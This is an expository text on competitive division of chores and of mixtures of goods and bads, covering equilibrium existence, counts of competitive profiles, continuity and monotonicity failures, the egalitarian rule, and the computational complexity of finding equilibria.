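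The competitive solution for chores is therefore still welfarist, since the set of feasible disutility profiles is enough to find the competitive ones. But it is no longer Nash's bargaining solution with a disagreement point of zero, because Nash assumed that some agreement would benefit everyone, and no way of sharing chores is better than not having to do them. Bogomolnaia and colleagues note that other researchers had already proposed the critical points as an extension of Nash's solution to non-convex feasible sets.

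### Why optimizing the product does not help

Minimizing the product of disutilities, the counterpart of maximizing the product of utilities, does not give a competitive division, because the product is zero whenever one person does nothing. At (0, 4), agent 2 does all the work and agent 1 earns nothing, which is less than any positive earning requirement. With three or more people, the minimum can also be inefficient, because once one person is idle the product stays at zero however badly the others divide the chores.

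Maximizing the product over all allocations gives (3, 3), the solution for goods. Agent 1 does b and agent 2 does a and c, so each agent does what they mind most compared with the other. The overall maximum is inefficient in this way unless everyone has the same tastes, so neither the smallest nor the largest product identifies a competitive division.

However, the profile with the largest product *on the efficiency frontier* is a critical point. In the example, this is (1.5, 1.5). Bogomolnaia and colleagues use this fact to prove that a competitive division always exists. They start with the region of all profiles whose product is at least some number $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is large enough, every profile in the region is worse for everyone than some feasible one. As $\lambda$ decreases, the region grows until it first touches the frontier. The profiles that are no better for anyone than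 some feasible one form a convex set, so some plane supports this set at the point of contact. The region lies inside the set, so the plane also supports the region and must be its tangent plane. The point of contact is therefore critical.

The same authors suggest this profile as a natural choice when there are several competitive profiles, and prove that it is almost always unique. They don't argue that it is fairer than the others, and it is hard to think of a reason why it would be. A large product of utilities is attractive because the product is larger when utilities are higher or, for a given total, more evenly spread, but nobody wants a large product of disutilities for its own sake. For two people, they also mention taking the median of the competitive profiles.

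### How many profiles there can be

With two people and $m$ chores, there are at most $2m-1$ competitive profiles. If all the ratios $d_{1j}/d_{2j}$ are different, the frontier has $m$ edges and $m-1$ corners between them. The product has a single peak along any straight edge, so each edge contributes at most one profile from its interior, and each corner contributes at most one more. For three chores the limit is five. A small change to the example reaches it:

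| Both agents' disutility for c | Competitive profiles | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (0.975, 1.95), (1, 1.9), (1.45, 1.45), (1.9, 1), (2.45, 0.82) | 5 |
| 1 | (1, 2), (1.5, 1.5), (2, 1), (2.5, 0.83) | 4 |
| 1.1 | (1.55, 1.55), (2.1, 1), (2.55, 0.85) | 3 |
| 2 | (2, 2), (3, 1) | 2 |
| 3 | (2.5, 2.5) | 1 |

When c has a disutility of 0.9, the product has a peak just before the first inner corner and a dip at the corner. As the disutility rises to 1, the peak and the dip merge into the level point at (1, 2), and beyond 1 both disappear. The same happens at the other inner corner when the disutility reaches 2.

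The number of competitive divisions is odd except in degenerate cases. With two people, the product of their disutilities is zero at both ends of the frontier and positive in between, so peaks and dips alternate, beginning and ending with a peak. There is therefore one more peak than there are dips, and the total is odd unless a peak and a dip coincide. Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved this for two people or two chores, and conjectured it for any number of each. *Competitive Allocation of a Mixed Manna* (2020) confirmed the conjecture, again apart from degenerate cases.

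With $n$ people and two chores, the limit is $2n-1$. Suppose that three people have these disutilities for a and b: 1 and 3 for person 1, 1 and 1 for person 2, and 3 and 1 for person 3. There are five competitive divisions:

| Payments for a, b | Shares of a | Shares of b | Disutilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4, 9/4 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/9, 4/9, 4/9 | 4/3, 4/9, 4/9 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
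| 3/2, 3/2 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 |
| 2, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 |
| 9/4, 3/4 | 4/9, 4/9, 1/9 | 0, 0, 1 | 4/9, 4/9, 4/3 |

The limit follows from ordering the people by how much they mind a compared with b, from least to most. In an efficient division, people early in the order do only a, people late in the order do only b, and at most one person does both. That person can be any of the $n$. If nobody does both, the switch from a to b falls in one of the $n-1$ gaps between neighbors in the order. Each of these $2n-1$ patterns leads to at most one competitive profile.

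In the middle row, person 2 helps both of the others equally and gets only a fair share, like the flexible person in the earlier example with goods. But this example has other equilibria, including two in which person 2 helps only one of the others.

With more chores, this choice of whom to help makes the number of profiles grow exponentially. Suppose there are $n-1$ chores and $n-1$ specialists, each of whom has a disutility of 1 for a different chore and 3 for every other. One more person, who is flexible, has a disutility of 1 for every chore. For any group of $q \ge 1$ specialists, there is a competitive division in which the flexible person does a fraction $1/(q+1)$ of each chore in which the group specializes, and every specialist does the rest of their own chore. The chores with help pay $(q+1)/q$ and the others pay 1. The flexible person does only the highest-paid chores, while the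 specialists prefer their own chore, because any other is three times as unpleasant and pays at most twice as much.

Every choice of group gives a different profile, so there are at least $2^{n-1}-1$ profiles. With six people and five chores, the minimum is 31. The flexible person's disutility ranges from 1/2, when they help one specialist, to 5/6, when they help all five.

The number is always finite. If two people share chore $j$, then $d_{ij}/D_i$ is the same for both, which fixes the ratio of their disutilities. Once we know who does which chores, these ratios and the total amount of work determine the whole profile. Nobody knows the exact maximum for general numbers of people and chores. Brânzei and Sandomirskiy prove an upper bound of

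$$\min\left\{(2m+1)^{n(n-1)/2},\ (2n+1)^{m(m-1)/2}\right\},$$

which for six people and five chores is about 138 billion, so there is a wide gap between the known bounds.

For bads, no continuous path of equilibria connects two equilibria with different utility profiles, whereas equilibrium allocations of goods always form a single convex set. Liu and colleagues, and independently Kroer and colleagues, proved that finding even one equilibrium for bads is hard, which does not follow merely from there being many.

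### Is a chore just a good called "exemption"?

The Eisenberg–Gale theorem does not guarantee a unique result for chores, even if we treat exemptions from them as goods and give everyone a budget to buy them. Exemptions resemble goods because people want to do less of a chore, just as they want leisure, the opposite of labour.

With $n \geq 3$ people, one person can do a chore while the other $n-1$ are exempt, so there are $n-1$ units of exemption from each chore, but nobody can use more than one. Suppose that person 1 has disutilities of 4 and 1 for two chores, and persons 2 and 3 have 1 and 1. There are two units of each exemption, and if we ignore the limit of one per person, the equilibrium price of both is 3/4. Person 1 then spends the whole budget on the first exemption and gets 4/3 units, which means doing minus a third of the chore. If we impose the limit, doubling a full exemption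 adds nothing to its value, so utility is no longer homogeneous of degree one and the Eisenberg–Gale theorem doesn't apply. Bogomolnaia and colleagues trace the differences between goods and bads to these limits.

With two people, there is only one unit of each exemption, so nobody can end up with too much. The exemption market then works, but it solves a different problem, because it measures utility from doing all the chores, whereas the chore market measures it from doing none.

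In the original example, the exemption market gives (2, 1), which is one of the four competitive profiles. But suppose that both agents have a disutility of 3 for c. Agent 1 would then have a disutility of 7 from doing all the chores, and agent 2 a disutility of 6. The exemption market maximizes the product of the disutilities they are spared, $(7-D_1)(6-D_2)$, which gives (3, 2). The only competitive profile of the chore market is (2.5, 2.5). In both markets agent 1 does a and agent 2 does b, but agent 1 does two thirds of c in the exemption market and half of it in the chore market. If the agents bargained from an equal split of the chores, Nash's formula would give a third profile, (2.75, 2.25).

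The two markets differ because they let people consider different impossible bundles. In the chore market, a, b and c pay 0.4, 0.4 and 1.2. If exemptions had these prices, agent 1 would want to spend the whole unit of money on two and a half exemptions from b. In the exemption market, the prices are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. If these were payments for chores, agent 1 would want to do a twice and nothing else. If we forbid both kinds of bundle, so that people can choose only amounts from none to all of each chore, both (2.5, 2.5) and (3, 2) are equilibria. So imposing the true limits on exemptions brings back the multiple equilibria that the exemption market was supposed to remove.

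The choice of zero point also affects whether an agent who comes to dislike a chore more has to do more work. Suppose agent 1's disutility for b rises from 3 to 3.5. Agent 1 does none of b in either market. In the chore market, (2.5, 2.5) remains the only competitive profile. In the exemption market, being spared b now counts as a bigger benefit to agent 1, who has to make up for it by doing more of c. The profile moves from (3, 2) to (3.25, 1.75), so agent 1 does more work because of a chore that agent 2 was already doing. For people who share chores as equals, the chore market seems more reasonable on this point, even though it often fails to give a single answer. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016), in *Dividing goods and bads under additive utilities*, conclude that dividing bads is "not a mirror image of dividing goods". For two people, a half turn does take one frontier to the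 other, but it also moves the zero point from doing nothing to doing everything.

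## Mixtures of goods and bads, continuity and monotonicity

Many real division problems involve both goods and bads. Business partners who separate must divide their debts as well as their assets, and a department must assign courses that some teachers enjoy and others dread. The 2017 theorem about critical points is part of a more general result for such mixtures. That result specifies when a mixture behaves like a set of goods, with a single competitive profile, and when it behaves like a set of bads.

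The coefficients $u_{ij}$ can now be positive, zero or negative, and people must still take every item between them. Zero utility means receiving nothing.

### Prices of both signs

An item that somebody likes has a positive price. An item that everybody dislikes has a negative price, which is a payment to whoever takes it. Everyone has the same budget, either 1, 0 or −1, and someone with a budget of −1 has to earn one unit more than they spend. In a competitive division, each person receives a best bundle that their budget allows, and the bundles use up all the items. People with several best bundles must take the cheapest.

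The last condition prevents waste. Suppose person 1 values two items at 6 and 2, and person 2 values them at 0 and −1. If the prices are 3/2 and 1/2, person 2 could spend their whole budget of 1 on two thirds of the first item and gain no utility. If person 2 must choose the cheapest of their best bundles, they buy nothing, prices fall by half, and person 1 can afford both items.

With this condition, competitive divisions of mixed items are also efficient and envy-free, and they guarantee everyone a fair share.

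### Good news for everyone or bad news for everyone

Bogomolnaia and colleagues call a person *attracted* if some share of the items would give them positive utility, and *repulsed* otherwise. They distinguish three types of problem:

- In a *positive* problem, some allocation gives every attracted person positive utility and every repulsed person zero.
- In a *null* problem, it is possible to keep everyone at zero or above, but only by giving everyone exactly zero.
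- In a *negative* problem, every allocation leaves somebody below zero.

If someone can have positive utility while nobody is below zero, then all attracted people can have positive utility at once, so there is no fourth type. Suppose person 1 has positive utility, person 2 is attracted but has zero, and nobody is below zero. Person 1 can take a tiny fraction of everyone else's bundle and still have positive utility. The others keep slightly smaller copies of their old bundles, so nobody falls below zero. Person 1 now holds a little of every item and can give person 2 some of an item person 2 likes. Repeating this makes every attracted person's utility positive.

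**Theorem** (Bogomolnaia and colleagues, 2017). *Suppose that all utilities are continuous, concave and homogeneous of degree one.*

- *In a positive problem, the budget is 1. An allocation is competitive if and only if it maximizes the product of the attracted people's utilities among allocations that give them positive utility and the repulsed people zero. There is one competitive utility profile.*
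- *In a null problem, the budget is 0, and everyone gets a utility of zero.*
- *In a negative problem, the budget is −1. The competitive profiles are the critical points of the product of disutilities on the part of the efficiency frontier where everyone's utility is negative. There can be many of them.*

The proof for positive problems resembles the one for goods. The price of an item is still the largest claim on it, $u_{ij}/U_i$, but claims can be negative. If everyone is attracted, a positive problem also meets Nash's requirement that some agreement benefit everybody. The competitive profile is then the Nash bargaining solution with disagreement point zero, even if most of the items are bads.

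According to the theorem, the competitive division never leaves one person better off and another worse off than with nothing, because everyone has the same budget. If the budget is 0 or 1, everyone can afford to take nothing, so nobody's utility is below zero. If it is −1, everyone's utility is below zero. Anyone with a utility of zero or more could double their bundle, earning more money without lowering their utility, so the original bundle could not have been the cheapest of their best bundles.

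Other rules can give some people positive utility and others negative utility. In an example from Bogomolnaia and colleagues, agent 1 values a at 4 and b at −2, and agent 2 values them at 1 and −5. An equal split gives utilities of 1 and −2. The competitive division gives agent 1 all of b and three quarters of a, for utilities of 1 and 1/4. An egalitarian alternative gives both agents the same fraction of their largest possible gain over the equal split, for utilities of about 2.29 and −0.71.

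Agent 1 can object that the competitive division leaves them no better off than an equal split, while agent 2 gets the whole gain. If either agent may refuse to take part, a good reply is that agent 2 would refuse the egalitarian division. This reply is weaker when both agents are already responsible for the items, as heirs to a mortgaged house might be.

If agent 1 dislikes b more, both agents' utilities can change from positive to negative. When agent 1's utility for b is −4 instead of −2, the problem is null. When it is −5, agent 1 gets all of a and does nine tenths of b, and each agent's utility is −1/2.

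In a positive problem, a repulsed person takes no part in the division. Suppose two people like an item and a third dislikes it. The two who like it get half each. One of them might object that if each person owned a third of the item, teaming up with the person who dislikes it would give them two thirds. Under the competitive division, no one gains from such an alliance, because the third person has no use for their share.

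### Turning a good into a bad

Let a and b be the same chores as before, with disutilities of 1 and 3 for agent 1 and 2 and 1 for agent 2. Item c is worth $\lambda$ to both agents, so it is a good when $\lambda$ is positive and a chore when $\lambda$ is negative. Bogomolnaia and colleagues use this sequence to show how the competitive profiles change:

| $\lambda$ | Type | Competitive utility profiles | Number |
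|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | positive | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | positive | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| 2 | null | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | negative | (−0.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| 0 | negative | (−0.75, −1.5), (−1, −1), (−2, −0.67) | 3 |
| −1 | negative | (−1, −2), (−1.5, −1.5), (−2, −1), (−2.5, −0.83) | 4 |
| −2 | negative | (−2, −2), (−3, −1) | 2 |
| −3 | negative | (−2.5, −2.5) | 1 |

In the first four rows, agent 1 does a, agent 2 does b, and they share c equally. Suppose a and b each pay 1. The price of c is then $\lambda$, so each agent's half costs $\lambda/2$, and each needs a grant of $\lambda/2 - 1$ in addition to their pay. This grant is 1 when $\lambda = 4$, falls to zero when $\lambda = 2$, and becomes a tax of 1/2 when $\lambda = 1$. The three budgets in the theorem correspond to the three possible signs of the grant, with prices rescaled so that any nonzero grant or tax has size 1.

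A negative problem can still have a single competitive profile, as happens when $\lambda = 1$. When $\lambda = 0$, neither agent cares about c, so they are just dividing two chores. Agent 1 can do a and agent 2 can do b, but it is also competitive for agent 1 to do a third of b as well, or for agent 2 to do a quarter of a. Making c slightly attractive doesn't remove the extra profiles, and when $\lambda = 0.3$ there are five competitive profiles in total.

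Bogomolnaia and colleagues remark that when $\lambda = 1$, the competitive profile with the largest product of disutilities is the one that is best for agent 1. This doesn't fit the table, which has only one profile for $\lambda = 1$. When $\lambda = 0$, the profile with the largest product is (−2, −0.67), which is best for agent 2.

### Small changes in taste

For goods, small changes in people's values change the competitive profile only slightly. The feasible profiles and their products change gradually, and any profile far from the best one has a clearly smaller product, so a small change in values cannot make it the best. The same argument works for positive problems, but it requires a single best profile.

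A rule that selects one competitive division of chores must sometimes jump, even with two people and two chores. Suppose agent 1 has disutilities of 1 and 4 for a and b, and agent 2 has 1 and 2. In the only competitive division, agent 1 does a and 3/8 of b, and agent 2 does the rest of b. Now change the disutilities gradually:

1. Raise agent 2's disutility for a from 1 to 8. Agent 2 does no a, so the division stays competitive. Two others appear on the way, but neither is close to it, so the rule can't switch without jumping.
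2. Raise agent 1's disutility for a from 1 to just above 4. Agent 1's part of b shrinks to nothing as the disutility approaches 4, until each agent does one chore. Beyond 4, the only competitive division gives agent 2 all of b and 3/8 of a. Agent 2 suddenly has to do 3/8 of a chore that they dislike four times as much as b.

With two people, a rule can avoid such jumps if we leave the market aside and require only efficiency and no envy, because the efficient and envy-free profiles form a connected stretch of the frontier. But Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that with at least four people and two bads, no rule that selects a single profile is efficient, envy-free and continuous.

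Their proof uses the fact that the efficient and envy-free divisions can fall into separate pieces. Suppose four people have these disutilities:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Person 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Person 4 | 5 | 1 |

In one of the three pieces, person 1 does all of a and between 1/16 and 1/10 of b, and the other three share the rest of b equally. Another is its mirror image, in which person 4 does all of b and a little of a. The middle piece contains the obvious division, where persons 1 and 2 each do half of a and persons 3 and 4 each do half of b.

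Any path from the first piece to the middle one through efficient, envy-free divisions would have to pass through the division where person 1 does exactly a and the others each do a third of b. But person 2 would suffer 4/3 from their share of b and only 1 from all of a, so they would envy person 1.

Suppose the tastes of persons 3 and 4 change gradually, until person 3 has disutilities of 1 and 2 and person 4 has 2 and 1. The first piece stays unchanged, and the other two disappear. In the obvious division, for instance, person 3 would now rather do half of a than half of b. A rule that started in the middle piece or the mirror-image piece therefore has to jump. If the rule started in the first piece, we instead make the mirror-image change to the tastes of persons 1 and 2, and only the mirror-image piece remains.

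With $n$ people and two bads, the set of efficient and envy-free divisions can have as many as $(2n+1)/3$ disconnected pieces, rounded down. Bogomolnaia and colleagues don't know whether the set can also be disconnected when there are more than two goods. Even if it can, the competitive rule for goods is still a continuous way to choose from it.

Jumps matter in practice because people can state their tastes only roughly. Someone may have no firm reason to give a chore 21 points instead of 20, yet that one point could determine whether another person has to do a large part of a second chore.

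### Fewer chores, more work

A rule is *resource monotonic* if nobody loses when there is more of a good or less of a bad. Without this property, someone may have a reason to hide a good or stop others from getting rid of a chore.

The competitive rule for goods has this property when utilities are linear. The proof by Bogomolnaia and colleagues increases the supplies gradually and follows the pattern of who buys what. While the pattern stays the same, each group of people connected by the goods they share has a fixed total budget. The relative prices of the goods they buy are also fixed, because anyone who buys two goods must find them equally good value. If the supply of one of these goods grows, all the group's prices must fall in the same proportion, so everyone in the group gains. People outside the group are unaffected. When the pattern changes, continuity ensures that nobody's utility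 jumps. There are finitely many patterns, so nobody loses overall.

This result requires linear utilities. Moulin and Thomson showed in 1988 that when people want goods in fixed proportions, no efficient rule that guarantees fair shares is resource monotonic.

For chores, the first half of the argument still works. While the pattern stays the same, removing some of a chore raises the pay for the chores that are left, so people need to do less of them. But the second half fails because it relied on continuity. The failure extends beyond the competitive rule. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that, for bads, no efficient rule that selects a single utility profile can both guarantee fair shares and be resource monotonic.

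Suppose agent 1 has disutilities of 1 and 4 for chores a and b, and agent 2 has disutilities of 4 and 1. If each does the chore they mind less, both have a disutility of 1.

1. Under an efficient rule, at least one agent has a disutility of 1 or less. Otherwise both would prefer to do one chore each. Suppose it is agent 1. (If it is agent 2, exchange the roles of the agents and chores below.)
2. Reduce a to a ninth of its size. Agent 2's disutility from an equal split is now $\tfrac12\left(\tfrac49 + 1\right) = \tfrac{13}{18}$, and the fair-share guarantee limits agent 2's disutility to this amount.
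3. Agent 2 can therefore do at most 13/18 of b, which leaves at least 5/18 for agent 1.
4. Agent 1's disutility is at least $4 \times \tfrac{5}{18} = \tfrac{10}{9}$, which is more than before.

So agent 1 loses when most of their own chore, a, disappears, and has a reason not to mention ways to reduce it. In the competitive division after the change, agent 1 does almost half of b and has a disutility of about 2.06.

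For goods with the same numbers, reducing the amount of a doesn't create this conflict. Agent 1 starts with b and agent 2 with a, each worth 4 to its owner. When a shrinks, agent 2 gets some of b as compensation, and both agents end up with less. With chores, the agent whose work has become lighter compensates the other, and the compensation can outweigh the reduction in work.

The proof doesn't use prices, so it also applies to the egalitarian rule, under which agent 1's disutility rises from 1 to about 1.71. Dividing every chore equally is resource monotonic and guarantees fair shares, but it is inefficient. The competitive rule's failure to be monotonic is therefore a weak reason to prefer another efficient rule.

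### Chores that someone else does

The competitive rule also satisfies *Independence of Lost Bids* for both goods and bads. Bogomolnaia and colleagues call the number that a person attaches to an item a bid, and say that the bid is lost if the person receives none of the item. The property requires that an allocation the rule selects remains selected when someone's lost bid becomes less favorable, which for a chore means that the person dislikes it more. The competitive rule has this property because a person who wasn't taking an item has even less reason to take it at the same prices.

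In a mixed problem, we can therefore ignore how much people dislike an item that somebody else enjoys. When agent 2 valued b at −5 but agent 1 did all of it, the competitive division would have been the same if agent 2 had valued it at −500. The property also removes an easy way to cheat. It is hard to check afterwards how much someone would have minded a chore they never did.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that this property almost characterizes the competitive rule. Suppose that a rule

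- is efficient and independent of lost bids;
- gives people with identical tastes the same utility;
- never gives one person positive utility and another negative utility.

The rule must then select every competitive division. (This result assumes that changing the units of utility doesn't affect the selection, and that a rule which selects an allocation also selects all others with the same utilities.) If all the items are goods, or all are bads, the last condition holds automatically.

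The example with three chores shows how the proof works. In one competitive division, each chore pays 2/3, agent 1 does a and half of c, agent 2 does b and half of c, and both have a disutility of 1.5. If both agents had a disutility of 1 for every chore, their tastes would be identical, so an efficient rule would have to give each of them 1.5, as this division does. The true disutilities are higher only for chores the agent does none of, with b at 3 for agent 1 and a at 2 for agent 2. These are lost bids, so the rule must still select the division.

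For any other competitive division of chores, we can first set person $i$'s disutility for chore $j$ to $D_ip_j$. This equals the true disutility for the chores the person does and never exceeds it for the others, so the same argument applies.

If a rule for goods has these properties and selects a single profile, it must be the competitive rule. A rule for bads with the same properties must allow all four profiles in the example, so a rule that always selects one profile must violate at least one of the properties.

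### Choosing one division of chores

As we saw, we can choose the competitive profile with the largest product of disutilities or, when there are two people, the median profile. Bogomolnaia and colleagues also suggest the median when there are two bads, since the profiles have a natural order in that case too.

A third option is the egalitarian rule, which doesn't use the market. For chores, it selects the efficient division in which everyone suffers the same fraction of their total disutility from doing all the chores. In the example with three chores, the totals are 5 and 4, and the rule gives disutilities of (5/3, 4/3), a third of each agent's total. Agent 1 does a and two thirds of c, and agent 2 does b and a third of c.

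The next table applies the three rules to this example, with different disutilities for c:

| Both agents' disutility for c | Largest product | Median | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | (2.35, 0.78) | (1.35, 1.35) | (1.51, 1.19) |
| 0.8 | (1.4, 1.4) | (1.4, 1.4) | (1.56, 1.24) |
| 0.9 | (1.45, 1.45) | (1.45, 1.45) | (1.61, 1.29) |
| 1.1 | (1.55, 1.55) | (2.1, 1) | (1.72, 1.38) |

Only the egalitarian rule changes smoothly as the disutility for c rises. The largest-product rule jumps when this disutility is about 0.73, where making c slightly worse lowers agent 1's disutility by 1. The median rule jumps at 1, where two of the five competitive profiles merge and disappear, leaving a different one in the middle.

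The largest-product rule also gives a poor result for the two agents whose disutilities for the two chores are 1 and 4, and 4 and 1. They have three competitive profiles: (1, 1), where each agent does the chore they mind less, and the lopsided (2.5, 0.625) and (0.625, 2.5). Almost everyone would choose (1, 1), but its product is only 1, while the other two tie at about 1.56. The median and egalitarian rules both select (1, 1).

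The largest-product rule is also not independent of lost bids. Suppose agent 2 has disutilities of 2, 1 and 1 for a, b and c, and agent 1's disutilities are half as large. The only competitive profile is (1, 2), reached, for example, when agent 1 does a and agent 2 does b and c. Now let agent 1's disutilities for b and c rise to 3 and 1, as in the original example. This division is still competitive, but the rule now selects (1.5, 1.5). Agent 1 has to do half of c because they dislike the chores that agent 2 was doing more than before.

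The egalitarian rule has the same weakness. In the original example, if agent 1's disutility for b rises from 3 to 4, agent 1's total rises from 5 to 6. The rule then raises agent 1's disutility from 1.67 to 1.8, although agent 1 does none of b. Agent 1 would therefore gain by understating its dislike of b. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that small misreports generally pay off under this rule, as they do for goods. With chores, people gain by exaggerating their dislike of the chores they do and understating their dislike of the chores others do.

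With more than two people, the rule can also create envy. In the example with four people and two chores, the totals are 6, 5, 5 and 6, and the rule makes everyone suffer an eleventh of their total. Person 1 does 6/11 of a and person 2 does only 5/11, so person 1 envies person 2. Person 1 does more of a because they dislike b more, even though neither of them does any of b. Two people never envy each other under the rule, because it always guarantees fair shares.

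The egalitarian rule is better for people with flexible tastes than the competitive rule. In the earlier example with five specialists, one flexible person and five chores, the flexible person does a sixth of each chore in the competitive division that treats the specialists alike, but only a fourteenth of each under the egalitarian rule. Whenever an equal split is inefficient, the egalitarian rule makes everyone strictly better off than the equal split.

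Bogomolnaia and colleagues conclude that the egalitarian rule is more practical for bads. This seems right for two people, since the rule is then efficient, envy-free and continuous. In larger groups, the rule can require someone to do more of the same chore than a colleague, which is harder to justify. A competitive division may be easier to defend to the people involved, even if slightly different answers would have produced a very different division.

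The egalitarian rule is also harder to extend to mixtures. The usual version looks for an efficient division in which everyone is as well off as with some common bundle, but such a division may not exist. Suppose agent 1 values item a at 1 and item b at −2, while agent 2 values a at −2 and b at 1. The only efficient division gives each agent the item they like, so their utilities add up to 2. But their utilities from any common bundle add up to zero or less.

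A manager assigning chores can sometimes avoid having to choose a rule by adding something pleasant. In the example with three chores, suppose the agents also share a bonus worth $g$ to each of them. If $g > 3$, the problem becomes positive, and the only competitive profile gives each agent a utility of $(g-3)/2$.

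## Computing a competitive division of bads

Competitive divisions of bads are hard to compute because of the kind of point we have to find, not because there are many of them. A problem with many solutions can still be easy if any one of them will do. The earlier example with five specialists, a flexible person and five chores has at least 31 competitive profiles, but we can find one without any search by letting the flexible person do a sixth of every chore.

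For goods, the competitive division maximizes a concave function. Every better allocation therefore lies on the uphill side of the current one, so the gradient at a single point rules out about half of the possibilities. The ellipsoid method repeats this step to narrow the search. For bads, the competitive profiles are critical points of a non-convex problem, and the gradient at one point gives little information about where they are.

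Lowering the product of disutilities can even lead away from competitive profiles. The counterpart of the Eisenberg–Gale program for bads minimizes $\sum_i B_i\log D_i$, where $B_i$ is agent $i$'s earning requirement and $D_i$ is their disutility. This sum falls without limit as anyone's disutility approaches zero. *Competitive Equilibrium for Chores* (Chaudhury, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) calls these points *poles* and warns that standard methods usually end up there. In the running example, agent 1 has disutilities of 1, 3 and 1 for a, b and c, and agent 2 has 2, 1 and 1. The profile (2.6, 0.8) is close to the competitive profile (2.5, 5/6), but lowering the product along the frontier from there leads to (5, 0), where agent 2 does nothing.

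### PPAD, PLS and CLS

A competitive division of bads always exists, and when the inputs are fractions, its payments are fractions of reasonable length. We can also check a proposed division quickly. The remaining question is how long it takes to find one. NP-completeness, the best-known sign of a hard problem, is designed for problems that may have no solution. For problems that always have one, theorists use complexity classes based on why a solution exists.

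*PPAD* contains problems whose solution is the end of a path. Such a path runs through a huge collection of points joined by arrows, where each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. We know where one path starts, and a simple rule gives the neighbors of any point. That path must end somewhere, but it may be exponentially long.

*PLS* contains local improvement problems. Every candidate has a score, and a simple rule either finds a better neighbor or confirms that there is none. There are finitely many candidates, so the improvements must stop, but this may take exponentially many steps.

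*CLS* (continuous local search) contains problems that we can solve by following a continuous function downhill in small steps. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou introduced it in 2011, and Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani later proved that it consists of the problems that are in both PPAD and PLS.

Computing a competitive division of bads is in both PPAD and PLS, and therefore in CLS. It is in PPAD because the simplex-like algorithm in *Competitive Allocation of a Mixed Manna* follows a path to an equilibrium, and in PLS because a different algorithm reaches one by local improvements. The problem would be *CLS-complete* if it were at least as hard as every other problem in CLS, in which case a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of them.

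### Few people or few chores

If either the number of people or the number of chores is fixed, Brânzei and Sandomirskiy's algorithm finds all the competitive profiles in strongly polynomial time. It lists every pattern of who does which chores that can occur in an efficient division. For each pattern, it calculates the only disutilities that could be competitive and checks them with a maximum-flow computation.

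In the running example, agent 1 takes on chores in the order a, c, b, so there are five patterns. In three of them the agents share one chore, and in the other two the list is cut between two chores. Suppose they share c. A chore's payment equals $d_{ij}/D_i$ for everyone who does it, so the payment for c equals both $1/D_1$ and $1/D_2$, and the two disutilities must be equal. Chores a and b then pay the same as c. The payments add up to 2, so each chore pays 2/3 and both disutilities are 1.5. Agent 1 earns 2/3 from a and the remaining 1/3 by doing half of c.

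All five patterns pass the check here, although two give the same profile, (1, 2). If both agents' disutility for c is 3, the pattern in which agent 1 does only a fails. The agents' disutilities would be 1 and 4, and the payments for a, b and c would be 1, 1/4 and 3/4, but agent 2 would prefer to do a at those payments.

The restriction to few people or few chores matters because the number of possibilities grows quickly. With 100 chores, the earlier section's upper bound on the number of competitive profiles is about 8 million for three people and more than $10^{103}$ for ten. Garg and McGlaughlin (2020) found a polynomial-time algorithm for mixtures of goods and bads under the same kind of restriction.

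### Approaching from outside

Other algorithms allow any number of people and chores but find only an approximate equilibrium. In an *$\varepsilon$-approximate* equilibrium, the conditions on people's earnings, their choice of bundle and the coverage of each chore may each be off by a fraction of about $\varepsilon$.

Boodaghians, Chaudhury and Mehta (2021), in *Polynomial Time Algorithms to Find an Approximate Competitive Equilibrium for Chores*, avoid the poles by staying outside the feasible region. Their *exterior-point method* starts from disutilities so low that no division of the chores can achieve them, and works upwards:

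1. Find the feasible profile nearest to the current guess, and draw the line through it that has the current guess on one side and the whole feasible set on the other. (With more than two people, this is a plane.)
2. Take the profile on that line with the largest product of disutilities as the next guess.
3. Stop when the guess is feasible.

The final guess is a critical point, because the line through it is tangent to the product curve and supports the feasible set. In the example, the first guess is (1.2, 0.1), the nearest feasible profile is (2, 1), and the next guess is about (1.56, 1.39). This guess is still slightly too low to be feasible, and the feasible profile nearest to it lies on the edge where the disutilities add up to 3. The product on the line through that edge is largest at (1.5, 1.5), which is competitive.

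Finding the nearest feasible profile requires solving a convex quadratic program in every round. A small error in the solution can tilt the line and make the next guess wrong.

### A program without poles

For goods, the dual of the Eisenberg–Gale program uses prices instead of allocations and often leads to better algorithms. Duality theory does not provide such a program for bads, because the original problem is not convex. Chaudhury and colleagues guessed that they should maximize the function that the dual for goods minimizes:

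$$\text{maximize}\quad \sum_j p_j - \sum_i B_i\log\beta_i \qquad\text{subject to}\quad p_j \leq \beta_i d_{ij} \text{ for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Here $p_j$ is the payment for chore $j$, and $\beta_i$ is the most money that person $i$ can earn per unit of disutility. The critical points of this program are exactly the competitive equilibria. But the program also has poles, because the objective grows without limit if all the payments shrink towards zero or keep rising.

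The objective stays finite if we add the constraint that the payments sum to the total of the earning requirements, which every equilibrium already satisfies. An extra constraint can create new critical points, but Chaudhury and colleagues prove that this one does not. At any critical point of the new program, people do the same fraction of every chore, and each person earns exactly their requirement. Since the requirements add up to the payments for all the chores, that fraction must be 1, as it is without the constraint. Tao and Zheng extended the program to all convex disutilities that are homogeneous of degree one.

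Now that the total payment is fixed, only the logarithms matter. Liu and colleagues write the objective as a function of the payments alone:

$$\Psi(p) = -\sum_i B_i\log\beta_i(p), \qquad \beta_i(p) = \max_j\frac{p_j}{d_{ij}}.$$

When everyone has to earn 1, $1/\beta_i$ is the disutility person $i$ expects at these payments, so $\Psi$ is the logarithm of the product of these disutilities. Payments are competitive if and only if no small change that preserves their total raises $\Psi$ to first order.

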